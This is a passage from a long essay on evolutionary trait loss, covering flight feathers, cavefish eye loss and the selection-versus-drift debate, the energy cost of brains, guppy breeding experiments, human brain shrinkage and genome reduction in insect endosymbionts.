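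Within the feather, the difference between the two sides fades first. It has decreased even in some species that have been flightless for less than a million years. Barbs and barbules last far longer, and the only birds that have lost them belong to lineages that lost flight tens of millions of years ago. Cassowaries have wing feathers reduced to bare quills, but the ostrich, whose lineage lost flight earlier, still has both. No flightless bird has lost its feathers altogether.

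Saitta and colleagues offer two explanations for this order. Feathers take fewer resources to grow than muscle and bone, so a useless refinement in them reduces fitness only slightly, and the flat fitness curves of Lahti and colleagues would then predict slow decay by drift. The way feathers develop may also constrain the changes. The asymmetry appears late in a feather's growth, whereas barbs form early and later steps build on them. A mutation can more easily alter the last step than an early one. The measurements do not distinguish between these explanations, and both may be right.

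Selection can preserve a flightless bird's feathers because they still keep it warm and dry. Penguins use their wings to swim, and their feathers have become small, stiff and scale-like, with very broad shafts. The razorbill, a seabird that uses its wings in both air and water, has feathers much like those of other flying birds. Its extinct relative, the great auk, used its wings only in water and had much smaller flight feathers.

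### When predators return

Only about 64 species of flightless bird are alive today. Six of the 30 kinds in the feather study have recently died out, and nearly half of the 30 are rare or threatened. Extinction has probably removed mainly species that had recently lost flight on small islands, where they were easy prey for the cats and rats that people brought. If so, counts of living species make the loss of flight look rarer than it was, and few birds remain for studying its early stages.

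Conservationists face the same problem in captive breeding. Lahti and colleagues note that animals bred in safety can lose their defences against predators and then die at higher rates after release.

How a population fares when predators return depends partly on whether any of its members still have the old defence. Kitano and colleagues think that without the fully plated variant, the sticklebacks of Lake Washington might have died out before a suitable mutation appeared. The rails of Aldabra included no birds that could still fly when cats arrived.

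## Cavefish eyes and the dispute between selection and drift

The Mexican tetra, *Astyanax mexicanus*, is a small river fish of north-eastern Mexico and southern Texas. The species also lives in 33 known caves in Mexico, where most of the fish are pale and have no working eyes. Cave and surface fish can still interbreed, so geneticists can cross them and trace the differences to particular stretches of DNA. Others did the same with the stickleback's armour, although many more genes affect the tetra's eyes than the stickleback's armour.

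Darwin found it hard to imagine how useless eyes would harm an animal in the dark, so he attributed their loss entirely to disuse. Later biologists restated this idea in terms of neutral mutation and drift. Their opponents argue that selection removed the eyes, either because eyes use energy or because the genes that shrink them do something useful elsewhere in the body.

The fish colonised the caves at least twice. *A pangenome framework uncovers the role of deletions in repeated evolution* (2026) treats the cave fish of two neighbouring mountain ranges, the Sierra de Guatemala and the Sierra de El Abra, as separate lineages that each lost their eyes. In *The nature and distribution of putative non-functional alleles*, Policarpo, Legendre and colleagues (2024) report the same large deletion in fish from all ten caves they sampled in those ranges, but not in fish from a cave in a third area,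 Micos. They conclude instead that the fish of the two ranges share one cave-dwelling ancestor, and that only the Micos fish have a separate origin. If so, fish in different caves inherited many of their similarities from that ancestor, and biologists who count each cave as a separate case of eye loss are overcounting.

### An eye that starts and then breaks down

A cavefish embryo begins to form an eye, though a smaller one than a surface fish embryo does. Then the lens cells die. The retina keeps producing new cells, but they die too. By the fifth day the eye is breaking down, according to BrainFacts' *How the blind cavefish lost its sight* (2021), and skin and connective tissue later cover what remains. If researchers transplant a lens from a surface fish into a cavefish embryo, the eye recovers, which means much of the machinery for making an eye must still work.

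Most of the genes for sight are also intact. Policarpo and colleagues searched the genomes of 47 cavefish from four caves for damage to 86 genes involved in vision and the sensing of light. They found small disabling mutations in only four, and the fish in each of those caves still had some working copies of all four. Larger deletions had removed all or part of three others, which are involved in sensing light but not in forming images. The fish evidently went blind before most of their vision genes had time to decay. Changes in how genes act during development are a more likely cause of their blindness than the gradual decay of these genes.

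### How long the fish have been underground

The age of the cave populations limits how long the loss can have taken. Fumey, Hinaux and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence for late Pleistocene origin of Astyanax mexicanus cavefish*, estimated it from short, repetitive stretches of DNA that mutate quickly. Their method also estimates the size of each population and how many fish move between cave and surface:

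| Cave | Years since the split from surface fish (95% range) | Effective population size | Arrivals from the surface per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pachón | 5,110 (1,302–18,214) | 150 | 0.085% |
| Curva | 3,682 (350–13,874) | 50 | 0.128% |
| Chica | 798 (30–8,302) | 250 | 0.112% |
| Molino | 10,150 (2,002–24,990) | 150 | 0.049% |
| Caballo Moro | 4,074 (1,834–10,626) | 850 | 0.030% |
| Subterráneo | 770 (406–17,234) | 450 | 0.290% |

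The ages depend on an assumed mutation rate, and halving that rate would double them. A second method, which compared simulations with the single-letter DNA differences between Pachón and surface fish, mostly gave ages below 30,000 years.

Other estimates are much older. Culver, Kowalko and Pipan (2023), in *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life*, cite a split 161,000 to 191,000 generations ago as the result of the most comprehensive analysis. The date in years depends heavily on generation length. Tetras breed at about six months in the laboratory, which would make the split 80,000 to 95,000 years old. Fumey and colleagues assume 3.5 years in the wild, which would make it 560,000 to 670,000 years old. Policarpo and colleagues put most recent estimates at 20,000 to 200,000 years, and see the small number of broken vision genes as further evidence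 that the populations are young.

Sotala writes that a fish in a dark cave will lose its sight "over a few thousand years at most". The best estimates of Fumey and colleagues support this, because they imply that most of the caves in the table had blind fish within about 5,000 years of the split. The older dates leave the question open, because a population that has been underground for 100,000 years could have lost its eyes in the first 5,000 or over most of that time.

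Some blind fishes have been underground far longer. AlphaGalileo's *Dark ages* describes a genetic study of eastern US cavefishes, whose species entered caves and lost their eyes separately. The researchers used the neutral decay of useless vision genes as a clock, because a gene accumulates more damage the longer ago selection stopped preserving it. In the oldest species, the Ozark cavefish, the decay began up to 11 million years ago. The clock dates the start of genetic decay, and the eye itself may have shrunk much faster than the genes decayed.

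The Mexican fish may have lost their eyes quickly partly because the surface fish that colonized the caves already carried useful variants, as the sticklebacks' ancestors did. In the pangenome study, 24% of the deletions associated with cave life in one lineage, and 61% in the other, also occurred at low frequency in surface fish. The 24% figure is probably too low, because the researchers looked for deletions by comparing genomes with that of a surface fish from the same lineage, and would have missed any deletions that fish carried.

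### The energy an eye uses

*The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish* (Moran, Softley and Warrant, 2015) measured how much energy surface fish use for their eyes and optic tectum, the brain region that processes visual input. Vision's share of resting metabolism fell from 15% in a 1-gram fish to 5% in an 8.5-gram fish, because the eyes and brain make up less of a larger fish. Its share of total energy use would be smaller, since resting metabolism excludes activities such as swimming.

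Blindness probably saves little energy in the embryo, which still builds an eye and keeps making retinal cells. Culver and colleagues think the saving comes later, when the adult has no eyes to maintain. They also note that few researchers have checked whether food is scarce in these caves. Charles Breder, who studied the fish there in the 1940s, doubted that it was. But darkness makes food harder to find even where there is plenty.

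Cavefish save energy in other ways too. In *Eyeless Mexican Cavefish Save Energy by Eliminating the Circadian Rhythm in Metabolism* (2014), Moran, Softley and Warrant found that surface fish raise their metabolism during the day, even in constant darkness, while Pachón cavefish do not. When each form was kept in its natural light conditions, the cavefish used 27% less energy than the surface fish.

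*Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* argues against the energy explanation for a different blind cavefish, which finds its way by producing an electric field. Producing such a field can take up to a quarter of a fish's energy, so the study infers that food is plentiful and that the eyes decayed neutrally. This inference is weak because a hungry fish may well spend energy on a sense it uses and still benefit from losing its unused eyes.

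Selection can remove eyes only if the energy saved also raises fitness enough to outweigh drift in a small population. Pachón has an estimated effective population size of 150. At that size, a mutation that raises fitness by 1% is only about three times as likely to become fixed as a neutral one, while a mutation that raises it by 10% is about 30 times as likely. We don't know how much fitness a fish gains by saving 5% or 15% of its resting metabolism, but a gain of several per cent would be enough for selection to matter even in Pachón.

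### Eye loss as a side effect

Selection could also have removed the eyes through pleiotropy, even if blindness itself had no benefit. The main candidate is *sonic hedgehog*, a gene for a signalling protein that helps lay out the embryo. It is active over a wider area in cavefish embryos than in surface fish embryos. The stronger signal leads to the death of the lens and increases the number of taste buds. If extra taste buds help a fish find food in the dark, selection for them would also shrink the eyes.

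Culver and colleagues consider the most direct evidence for this to be an experiment in which researchers gave surface fish a version of the gene that heat could switch on. Switching it on could produce both degenerate eyes and more taste buds. The two traits also occur together in hybrids of cave and surface fish. But Culver and colleagues add that the natural level of the signal may not be high enough to have these effects.

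*Evolution of an adaptive behavior and its sensory receptors promotes eye regression* links small eyes to another useful trait. Some cavefish swim towards vibrations in the water, which they detect with sense organs on the skin. In the dark, fish that do this strike at prey more often. Two stretches of DNA affect this behaviour, as well as eye size and the number of these organs around the eye socket. One gene in each stretch may influence all three traits, but several neighbouring genes, each affecting one trait, would produce the same pattern in a cross.

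Espinasa, Bibliowicz and colleagues (2014), in *Enhanced prey capture skills in Astyanax cavefish larvae*, showed that cavefish are already better than surface fish at catching prey in the dark during their first month. They removed the lenses of young surface fish, but the resulting change in eye development did not account for the difference. Smaller eyes also gave second-generation hybrid larvae no advantage. These results count against a shared cause for eye loss and early feeding skill, though they don't exclude a benefit from eye loss later in life.

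The evidence for pleiotropy is strongest for the loss of pigment. Albino cavefish have mutations in the gene *oca2*, and these mutations differ between caves. When researchers disabled the gene in surface fish, the fish were albino and slept less. The DNA around *oca2* shows signs of selection in several caves. Less sleep might leave more time to feed, but nobody has shown that it helps a fish in a cave.

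### What drift could do in the time available

Drift is strong in the caves because the populations are so small. Whether it had enough time depends on what has to be lost. Culver and colleagues cite a calculation by Chakraborty and Nei for Pachón, which assumes 50,000 years underground, five years per generation and one disabling mutation per 100,000 copies of a gene per generation. They give the chance that drift has fixed a broken copy of a given gene as about 63%. But 50,000 years is only 10,000 generations, and those figures give

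1 − e^(−10,000 × 0.00001) ≈ 10%

A chance of 63% would take 100,000 generations.

But sight depends on many genes. If breaking any one of a hundred genes would ruin it, and each has a 10% chance of being broken, at least one almost certainly is. Drift could therefore have blinded the fish within 10,000 generations. Drift is much less likely to have reduced the whole eye to a remnant under the skin in that time, unless a few mutations with large effects on development happened to spread.

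### Do the mutations all point the same way?

In 2007 Protas and colleagues tried to tell selection from drift by checking whether each stretch of cave DNA increases or decreases a trait. They crossed cave and surface fish, measured the descendants, and looked for places in the genome where the cave version was associated with a larger or smaller eye. They reasoned that if drift had caused the difference, some cave versions should enlarge the eye and others shrink it, whereas under selection for smaller eyes nearly all should shrink it.

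At every genetic location that Protas and colleagues linked to eye or lens size, the cave version made the eye or lens smaller. At the locations linked to the number of pigment cells, some cave versions increased the number and others decreased it. They concluded that selection had shrunk the eyes, while drift, or selection on other effects of the same genes, had reduced the pigment.

The reasoning depends on how likely random mutations are to shrink an eye. Suppose a study finds ten locations that affect eye size. If mutations were equally likely to enlarge or shrink an eye, the chance that all ten would shrink it is 1 in 1,024. But most mutations that affect an organ as complicated as an eye probably damage it. If 90% of them shrink it, the chance that all ten do so without any selection is 0.9^10, or 35%. Culver and colleagues make this objection to a later version of the test, published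 in 2015. They think the contrast between eyes and pigment may reflect the kinds of mutation that arise in each.

The pigment result is no stronger as evidence for drift, because *oca2* seems to have been under selection. To make the test convincing, researchers would need to know how often new mutations enlarge or shrink a surface fish's eye in the absence of selection.

### Stop signals and deletions

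More recently, researchers have looked for traces of selection in whole genomes. In *Population Genomics of Premature Termination Codons in Cavefish With Substantial Trait Loss*, Roback, Ferrufino and colleagues (2025) examined mutations that put a stop signal in the middle of a gene, so the cell makes a shortened protein that usually doesn't work. According to a summary by the Society for Molecular Biology and Evolution, they sequenced 138 fish from 12 populations. In some caves, up to 30% of these mutations had become common, compared with less than 2% in any surface population.

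Roback and colleagues found that relaxed selection explains most of this. The stop signals occurred mainly in genes that selection constrains only weakly. In simulations of a small cave population, drift alone produced as many common stop signals as the researchers had observed, even though losing a gene brought no benefit.

They also found exceptions, including *pde6c*, a gene that light-sensing cells use. The DNA around it shows signs of selection, and mammals that live underground have lost the same gene. When the researchers disabled *pde6c* in surface fish, the fish had smaller eyes and responded less to moving patterns. This experiment shows that losing the gene can shrink an eye, but not that selection favoured the loss.

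The pangenome study looked at deletions of at least 50 DNA letters. A *pangenome* combines several complete genomes, here from one surface fish and three cavefish, so researchers can detect DNA that a single reference genome would miss. Among 120 fish, the study found 2,431 deletions that were common in at least one cave and absent from all the surface fish sampled. In 67 genes, the two cave lineages had different deletions.

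The researchers tested for selection by looking for *selective sweeps*, stretches of DNA that vary unusually little because they were inherited along with a beneficial variant that spread quickly. They found sweeps in 99% of the 67 genes, but in only 8% to 15% of genes without large insertions or deletions. They concluded that repeated selection, more than drift, had probably made these deletions common.

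The contrast is less impressive than it looks, because the 67 genes are very long. Their median length is about 231,000 letters, while genes without large insertions or deletions have a median of about 4,800. The researchers searched in windows of 5,000 letters and counted a gene if any window contained a sweep. A gene in the first group spans about 46 windows, and a typical gene in the second spans one or two. If every window had an 8% chance of containing a sweep, a gene with 46 windows would have at least one with a probability of

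1 − 0.92^46 ≈ 98%

This treats the windows as independent, but neighbouring windows are not, so the true figure would be lower. Even so, length could account for much of the difference.

The study notes that a sweep in the same gene does not prove that selection favoured the deletion. Only 14 of the 2,431 deletions affect the parts of genes that end up in the finished RNA. In Pachón fish, genes with a fixed deletion were no more likely than other genes to have changed activity in the developing eye. But these deletions lie more often than expected by chance in regions that earlier crosses had linked to cave traits.

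Both studies can be right about the mutations they examined. Roback and colleagues looked for what explains broken genes across the whole genome, and most genes that break in a cave may have little effect on fitness. The pangenome study bases its case for selection on 67 genes that changed in both lineages, where repeated selection is most likely to show. Selection might have shrunk the eye through a few genes, and drift might have disabled the others once the fish were blind. But the evidence for widespread relaxed selection is stronger, because simulations without any beneficial losses reproduce the pattern.

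### Sighted fish keep arriving

Surface fish still get into many of the caves, and this is a problem for an explanation based on drift alone. Suppose that a variant causing blindness is neutral in a cave and absent outside. Mutation creates it at a rate u per generation, while immigrants bring in working copies at a rate m. On average, its share of the population settles at about

u / (u + m)

With a mutation rate (u) of one in 100,000 and a migration rate (m) of 0.085%, the estimate for Pachón, only about 1% of gene copies would be broken. If blindness were neutral, it would remain rare because arriving fish would keep bringing in working copies.

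Culver and colleagues describe a fuller model by Cartwright and colleagues (2017), in which drift predominates only if immigration is rarer than mutation. Even the lowest immigration rate in the table, 0.03%, is 30 times the mutation rate used here. For selection to predominate, the advantage of a blindness variant must exceed about 48 times the immigration rate, or about 4% in Pachón and 14% in Subterráneo. Advantages this large are possible if vision takes 5% to 15% of a fish's resting metabolism.

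The argument depends on the accuracy of the immigration estimates. Fumey and colleagues had estimated a small, steady flow of surface fish into the Curva cave. But Policarpo and colleagues found that all seven disabled genes they detected there had reached fixation, and they concluded that the cave is now completely isolated. If surface fish cannot reach the cave, immigration would not counteract drift there.

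In another cave, Toro, so many surface fish arrive and interbreed with the cavefish that eyes range from absent to nearly normal in size. Policarpo and colleagues checked 30 of these fish for disabled versions of six genes and found that fish with more disabled genes had smaller eyes. The six genes may not be the cause, because a fish with more cave ancestry would have both more disabled genes and smaller eyes. But blind fish persist in Toro even though surface fish keep arriving, as expected if selection favours blind fish in the dark.

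Eyed and eyeless fish also live together in Caballo Moro, where daylight reaches part of the cave. Few surface fish arrive there, by the estimate in the table. If sight lowered fitness by even 5%, so little immigration would keep working copies of a vision gene at only about 0.03% / 5%, or 0.6%, of the total. The eyed fish therefore probably have some advantage there, perhaps because they can see in the lit part.

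## Measurements of brain cost and cases of brain reduction

Blind cavefish save energy on brain tissue as well as eyes, because vision also needs the optic tectum. The rest of the brain uses energy too, and selection should shrink it if that energy is worth more to the animal than the abilities it supports. Biologists have measured how much energy brains use, bred fish for larger and smaller brains, and found many animals whose brains have become smaller.

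### The energy a brain uses

*Ratio of central nervous system to body metabolism in vertebrates* (Mink, Blumenschine and Adams, 1981) compared 42 species and found that most vertebrates use 2% to 8% of their resting metabolism on the brain and spinal cord. *From a Demand-Based to a Supply-Limited Framework of Brain Metabolism* reports that the brain uses 8% of the body's energy in mice, 13% in monkeys and 20% to 25% in people, although it makes up only 2% to 3% of body mass in all three.

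Much of the difference in brain energy use between species comes from the number of neurons. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) estimated that glucose use per neuron varies by only 40% across six species of rodents and primates. A brain with twice as many neurons therefore needs roughly twice as much glucose.

According to *The restless brain*, a mental task often raises the brain's energy use by less than 5% above its resting level. Neurons signal by letting charged atoms flow across their membranes, and they must then pump those atoms back. *The myth of the metabolic baseline* attributes about half of the cerebral cortex's energy use to this pumping. Connections between neurons use energy even when idle, partly because nerve endings store their chemical messengers in tiny sacs that constantly leak protons. Pulido and Ryan (2021)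 found in *Synaptic vesicle pools are a major hidden resting metabolic burden of nerve terminals* that making up for this leak accounts for up to 44% of a connection's resting energy use.

An animal therefore saves much less by leaving a mental ability unused than a bacterium saves by switching off its spore genes. To save more, the animal has to lose neurons or connections. A person with a tenth fewer neurons would save about 2% of resting metabolism, and a vertebrate whose brain uses 5% of its resting metabolism would save about 0.5%.

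### The expensive-tissue hypothesis

People have large brains, yet they don't use correspondingly more energy per kilogram at rest. In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the *expensive-tissue hypothesis* to explain this. As *Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis' prediction of inter-tissue competition using causal modelling* summarises it, a better diet let our ancestors manage with a smaller and less specialised gut, and the energy this saved went to the brain.

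If the trade-off held across mammals, species with large brains for their body size should have small guts. Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011) tested this in 100 mammal species, including 23 primates, in *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size*. According to Potts (2011) in *Big brains explained*, they found that the typical trade-off in mammals is between brain size and fat reserves. Fat uses little energy, so this is not the competition Aiello and Wheeler had proposed between two organs that use a lot of energy. In the Live Science article *Costs of 'Expensive' Human Brain Still Up For Debate*, Aiello said that there may be no single answer for humans, and that a smaller gut, more body fat and our way of moving could all have contributed.

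Other comparisons gave mixed results. Tsuboi, Husby and colleagues (2014), in *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis*, found that cichlid fishes with larger brains have smaller guts and invest more in each brood. But *Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions* cites a study of small mammals that found no relationship between brain size and gut length. Bats with larger brains have smaller testes, but this doesn't hold for mammals in general.

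Isler and van Schaik proposed a broader version, the *expensive brain hypothesis*. *Elevational Variation in Organ Size and Brain–Viscera Energetic Trade-Offs* explains that, under this hypothesis, an animal can support a larger brain either by taking in more energy or by spending less on any other costly tissue or activity, including reproduction. This version fits more of the data, partly because it rules out less. A researcher who finds no trade-off with the gut can still look for one with muscle, growth or the number of young.

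### Breeding guppies for brain size

Species differ in much besides brain size, which makes these comparisons hard to interpret. A group at Uppsala University avoided this problem by breeding for brain size within a single species, using guppies whose ancestors came from a river in Trinidad. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning test* reports that the group started with three separate stocks of 75 breeding pairs and bred two lines from each, one for large brains relative to body length and one for small. By the fifth generation, the large-brained and small-brained lines differed by 15.4% in relative brain size and by 11.9% in number of neurons.

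Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) ran the first learning test after only two generations, as reported in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. They put a card with two symbols at one side of a female's tank and a card with four at the other, with food beside only one card. Later they showed the cards without food and recorded which side the fish swam to first. Large-brained females did better. They also had smaller guts, as Aiello and Wheeler's hypothesis predicts, and the large-brained lines produced fewer offspring. A larger brain therefore probably lowered fitness in a tank with regular food and no predators.

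Later work found further disadvantages of large brains. Kotrschal (2015) reports that large-brained females grew more slowly for their first ten weeks and did not compensate for their smaller guts by digesting food more efficiently. *Selection for brain size impairs innate, but not adaptive immune responses* reports that selection for larger brains also weakened the innate immune response, which acts against any intruder without prior exposure.

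The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that the first test had measured learning. They suggested that small-brained fish might have eaten less during training, or that large-brained fish might have preferred four symbols from the start. Kotrschal and colleagues replied that every fish ate daily, since the training food was all they got. They had also tested untrained fish from the same lines and found no significant difference in preference. But finding a significant difference among trained fish and not among untrained fish does not establish that training was responsible. That would require comparing the two results directly.

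Tests of other abilities gave mixed results. In *A larger brain confers a benefit* (2014), Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues found that large-brained males were faster to learn the way through a maze to a female. But when researchers gave 96 seventh-generation females a task in which the rewarded choice kept switching, brain size did not predict how the fish learned. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, Aiello said it was too early to extend the result beyond guppies and hoped for similar experiments in mammals such as mice.

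### Islands, mountains and farms

Brains have also shrunk without artificial selection. *Reconstructing the ups and downs of primate brain evolution* lists apparent decreases in birds, bats, elephants, hippopotamuses and bovids, the family that includes cattle and goats. The evidence for bats is indirect, because biologists estimate ancestral brain sizes from those of living species. Some decreases happened on islands where the whole animal became smaller, but others did not.

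*Myotragus balearicus* was a dwarf goat that lived on Majorca. The inside of a braincase preserves the brain's outline, so the goat's skull shows which parts of its brain shrank. These included the olfactory bulbs, which process smell, and the rear part of the cortex, which in mammals mainly handles vision. Both senses help an animal detect predators, and Majorca had no predatory mammals. But Orgebin (2025), in *Virtual endocast of the late Miocene Hoplitomeryx matthei*, examined another island ruminant, from Gargano in what is now Italy, and found only a minor reduction in brain size and no such loss in either region.

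Scarce resources may favour smaller brains too. In American deer mice and African vlei rats, populations high in the mountains have smaller brains than those lower down. *Counter-gradient variation* describes this as consistent with the difficulty of supplying a large brain with oxygen and fuel at altitude.

Domestic animals typically have smaller brains relative to body size than their wild ancestors. Lesch, Kotrschal and colleagues (2022), in *The expensive-tissue hypothesis may help explain brain-size reduction during domestication*, suggest that energy trade-offs could be part of the reason. Selection for tameness is another possibility. A popular explanation for floppy ears and white patches traces them to one group of cells in the embryo, but it has only an indirect connection to the brain. Relative brain size also falls if breeders make the body heavier without changing the brain,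 so a smaller ratio does not by itself establish that the brain shrank.

### A brain that shrinks every winter

The common shrew loses brain tissue and grows it back within its lifetime. According to *Seasonal and comparative evidence of adaptive gene expression in mammalian brain size plasticity*, a young shrew reaches its first full size in summer, then loses up to 26% of its brain mass and 18% of its body mass in autumn. It regrows some or all of the loss in spring, before mating. If both maximum losses occur in the same animal, its brain shrinks by about 10% relative to its body (0.74 / 0.82 ≈ 0.90).

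The shrew begins to shrink before winter arrives, and how much it shrinks varies with place and temperature. This supports the idea that shrinking is an adaptation to cold and scarce food rather than damage caused by hunger. *Profound seasonal changes in brain size and architecture in the common shrew* (Lázaro, Hertel and colleagues, 2018) describes changes in the brain's structure as well as its size. The gene-expression study reports signs of adaptation in genes whose activity changes with the seasons and also differs between shrews and other mammals.

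Shrews evolved the ability to do without part of their brain for a season, while keeping the genes for a full-sized one. In Lahti and colleagues' framework, this seasonal shrinkage is a reversible loss without genetic change, like the loss of vigilance in moose that grow up without predators.

### Have human brains shrunk?

DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021), in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size*, compiled the brain volumes of 985 skulls of humans and extinct apes from the past ten million years and looked for points at which the trend changed. They found that brains began to grow faster about 2.1 million years ago, that growth slowed about 1.5 million years ago (or nearly 2 million if they included two small-brained human species), and that a sharp decline began about 3,000 years ago. At their estimated rate of decline, brains shrank by 11% over those 3,000 years.

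DeSilva and colleagues suggest that people came to rely on knowledge stored in writing and in other people's heads, so each person could manage with a smaller brain. This is the closest biological counterpart to Bostrom's outsourcers, who give up an ability once others can supply it. DeSilva and colleagues compare people with ants, whose colonies make decisions collectively. But *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants* calls the evidence on ants equivocal, and notes that workers in some species with larger colonies have relatively larger brains.

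Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction in brain size?*, rejected the finding. They pointed out that 578 of the skulls were from the last 100 years and only 23 were from 5,000 to 1,000 years ago, the period that matters most. When they restricted the data to our own species and averaged the skull measurements within each century, the change 3,000 years ago disappeared. They concluded that human brain size had been stable for 300,000 years.

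In their reply, DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues (2023), in *Human brains have shrunk*, accepted that their sample was skewed. They objected that averaging by century gives one ancient skull as much weight as hundreds of recent ones. The objection is sound, because the averaging turned 578 recent skulls into a single data point, and a test on such data could easily miss a recent decline. They also removed a disputed collection, added skulls from the thinly sampled period and compared averages:

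| Skulls | Average volume (cubic centimetres) |
|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 300,000 to 11,700 years ago (136 skulls) | 1,458 |
| Recent people, 2021 data | 1,297 |
| Recent people, revised data | 1,304 |
| Recent people, 5,288 skulls from 122 populations | 1,349 |
| Recent people, weighted by each continent's population | 1,328 |

Every recent average is at least 100 cubic centimetres below the older one. Several earlier studies found similar reductions, including one that covered more than 14,000 skulls. A reduction since the last ice age is therefore likely, but its date is much less certain. DeSilva and colleagues found that skulls from the past 3,000 years are significantly smaller than earlier ones, but they would also be smaller if brains had shrunk 10,000 years ago, because the earlier group includes the large ice-age skulls. *Why did the human brain size evolve* describes a model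 that produces a decrease of only about 20 grams, starting about 180,000 years ago.

The cause is also uncertain. The decline in body weight explains only part of the change, about 22 millilitres by one estimate that the 2021 paper cites. An earlier study found a 10% reduction in a sample from East Asia and Australia. Aboriginal Australians lived by hunting and gathering until Europeans arrived, so if their brains shrank too, the rise of complex societies can't be the whole explanation.

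Energy savings alone would have had to be very effective. Geneticists estimate a trait's change per generation by multiplying the strength of selection on it by the share of its variation that is inherited. The reduction is about one standard deviation, a measure of how much people typically differ. If it took 3,000 years, or about 120 generations, and half the variation is inherited, the required strength of selection is

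(1 / 120) / 0.5 ≈ 0.017

For selection to have reduced human brain size, people with brains one standard deviation smaller would have had to leave about 1.7% more descendants. Such a brain is about a tenth smaller and saves about 2% of resting metabolism, so nearly all of the energy saved would have had to go toward producing more descendants. If the reduction were spread over 10,000 years, an advantage of 0.5% would be enough. Poorer nutrition could also have reduced brain size without any genetic change.

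### Brain size and mental abilities

Selection probably reduces intelligence when its upkeep outweighs its benefits. The guppies are the best evidence, because researchers measured benefits and costs in the same lines. For most of the other animals, biologists know that the brain shrank but have to infer what the reduction saved and which abilities declined. The known reductions are partial. They can be concentrated in particular brain regions, as in *Myotragus*, which suggests that selection acts on separate abilities more than on intelligence as a whole.

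Brain size is a poor guide to any one of those abilities. *Evolution of cellular architecture and function of the hippocampus* notes that mammal brains range from 0.04 grams in the Etruscan shrew to 10 kilograms in the sperm whale, while mental abilities vary far less. DeCasien and colleagues, whom Bownds (2022) quotes in *Questioning common claims about human brain evolution*, add that the same change in size can affect mental abilities differently across lineages, because different parts of the brain have changed. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* places the reduction in human brain size after our ancestors began to think in symbols.

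None of these studies measured consciousness or feeling, so none documents the loss of either. A smaller brain is not evidence of such a loss. DeSilva and colleagues cite research suggesting that even an ant's tiny brain may not rule out consciousness. Whether ants are conscious is disputed, and nobody has a test that could settle the question for an ant, a winter shrew or *Myotragus*.

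## Genomes of symbionts and parasites

Aphids feed on plant sap, which contains too little of several amino acids they need. The bacterium *Buchnera aphidicola* makes these amino acids for them. It is an *endosymbiont*, an organism that lives inside the cells of another species, in this case special cells in the aphid's body. Its free-living relative *E. coli* has a genome of about 4.6 million DNA letters. According to *Contrasting Genomic Trajectories of Bartonellaceae Symbionts of Planthoppers*, *Buchnera* genomes have between 412,000 and 671,000.

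Biologists have to infer *Buchnera*'s gene losses by comparing living species, because the losses happened too long ago for frozen samples or museum skins to help.

### Reconstructing the losses

If several free-living relatives of *Buchnera* have a gene that *Buchnera* lacks, the simplest explanation is that their common ancestor had the gene and *Buchnera*'s lineage lost it. Choosing the history with the fewest changes is called *parsimony*. Delmotte, Rispe and colleagues (2006) applied it to the symbionts of aphids, carpenter ants and tsetse flies in *Tempo and mode of early gene loss in endosymbiotic bacteria from insects*, and reconstructed a free-living ancestor with 1,983 genes. The real ancestor probably had more, because their method leaves out genes without a clear counterpart in the free-living relatives.

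The order and size of the losses are harder to work out. *Buchnera* lacks eight neighbouring genes, which looks like one large deletion, but the ant symbiont *Blochmannia* lacks only one of them. If the two bacteria descend from the same symbiont, that ancestor had lost one gene, and *Buchnera*'s lineage lost the other seven later. When Delmotte and colleagues added the ant and tsetse fly symbionts to the comparison, the number of apparent early losses of ten or more neighbouring genes fell from 44 to 19. The lower count assumes that the bacteria share a symbiotic ancestor, which other researchers dispute. If *Buchnera* became a symbiont independently, it could have lost all eight genes at once.

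A close free-living relative makes it much safer to infer which genes a symbiont's ancestors had. Boyd, James and colleagues (2024), in *Stochasticity, determinism, and contingency shape genome evolution of endosymbiotic bacteria*, compared 34 lineages of *Sodalis* bacteria in lice that eat dove feathers. The lice acquired these bacteria many times from similar free-living ancestors. A free-living relative, *Sodalis praecaptivus*, has 3,932 genes on its chromosome. For 3,645 of them, at least one louse symbiont still has a working copy or a recognisable remnant, so the ancestors must have had nearly the same set.

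### From a working gene to no gene

Gene loss begins when the host supplies something the bacterium used to make or find for itself, which relaxes selection on the genes for that task. The louse symbionts, for example, have lost the pathways for making amino acids, which the lice get in plenty from feathers, but all of them can still make folate and biotin, two B vitamins that the lice need.

Living inside an insect also makes drift stronger. A mother passes only a small sample of her bacteria to each offspring, so every generation goes through a bottleneck. Bacteria in different insects rarely come into contact, and *Buchnera* can no longer take up foreign DNA. As a result, there is almost no *recombination*, the mixing of DNA from different individuals, and a lost gene is almost never regained.

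Under these conditions, slightly harmful mutations can reach fixation. Some disable genes, turning them into pseudogenes. Deletions then remove the remnants, because in bacteria deletions tend to remove more DNA than insertions add. This *deletion bias* can shrink a genome even if a shorter one has no advantage. The process is slow. Delmotte and colleagues cite an estimate that a pseudogene takes 40 to 60 million years to disappear completely from *Buchnera*.

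Most of *Buchnera*'s gene losses came early. Its lineage lost more than a thousand genes before the living strains separated, but the strains have since lost only about one gene every two to three million years. Delmotte and colleagues ranked genes by a DNA feature associated with heavy use in *E. coli*, and found that the symbionts' common ancestor had already lost 123 of the 158 lowest-ranked genes but only 22 of the 166 highest-ranked. During this early period, purifying selection was still protecting the most important genes while drift removed others.

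### Muller's ratchet

The lack of recombination also exposes symbionts to Muller's ratchet. By chance, all the members of a population with the fewest harmful mutations may die without offspring. Without recombination, the population can regain members with so few only through a rare mutation that reverses the damage. The ratchet has then "clicked", and the minimum number of harmful mutations carried by any member has risen.

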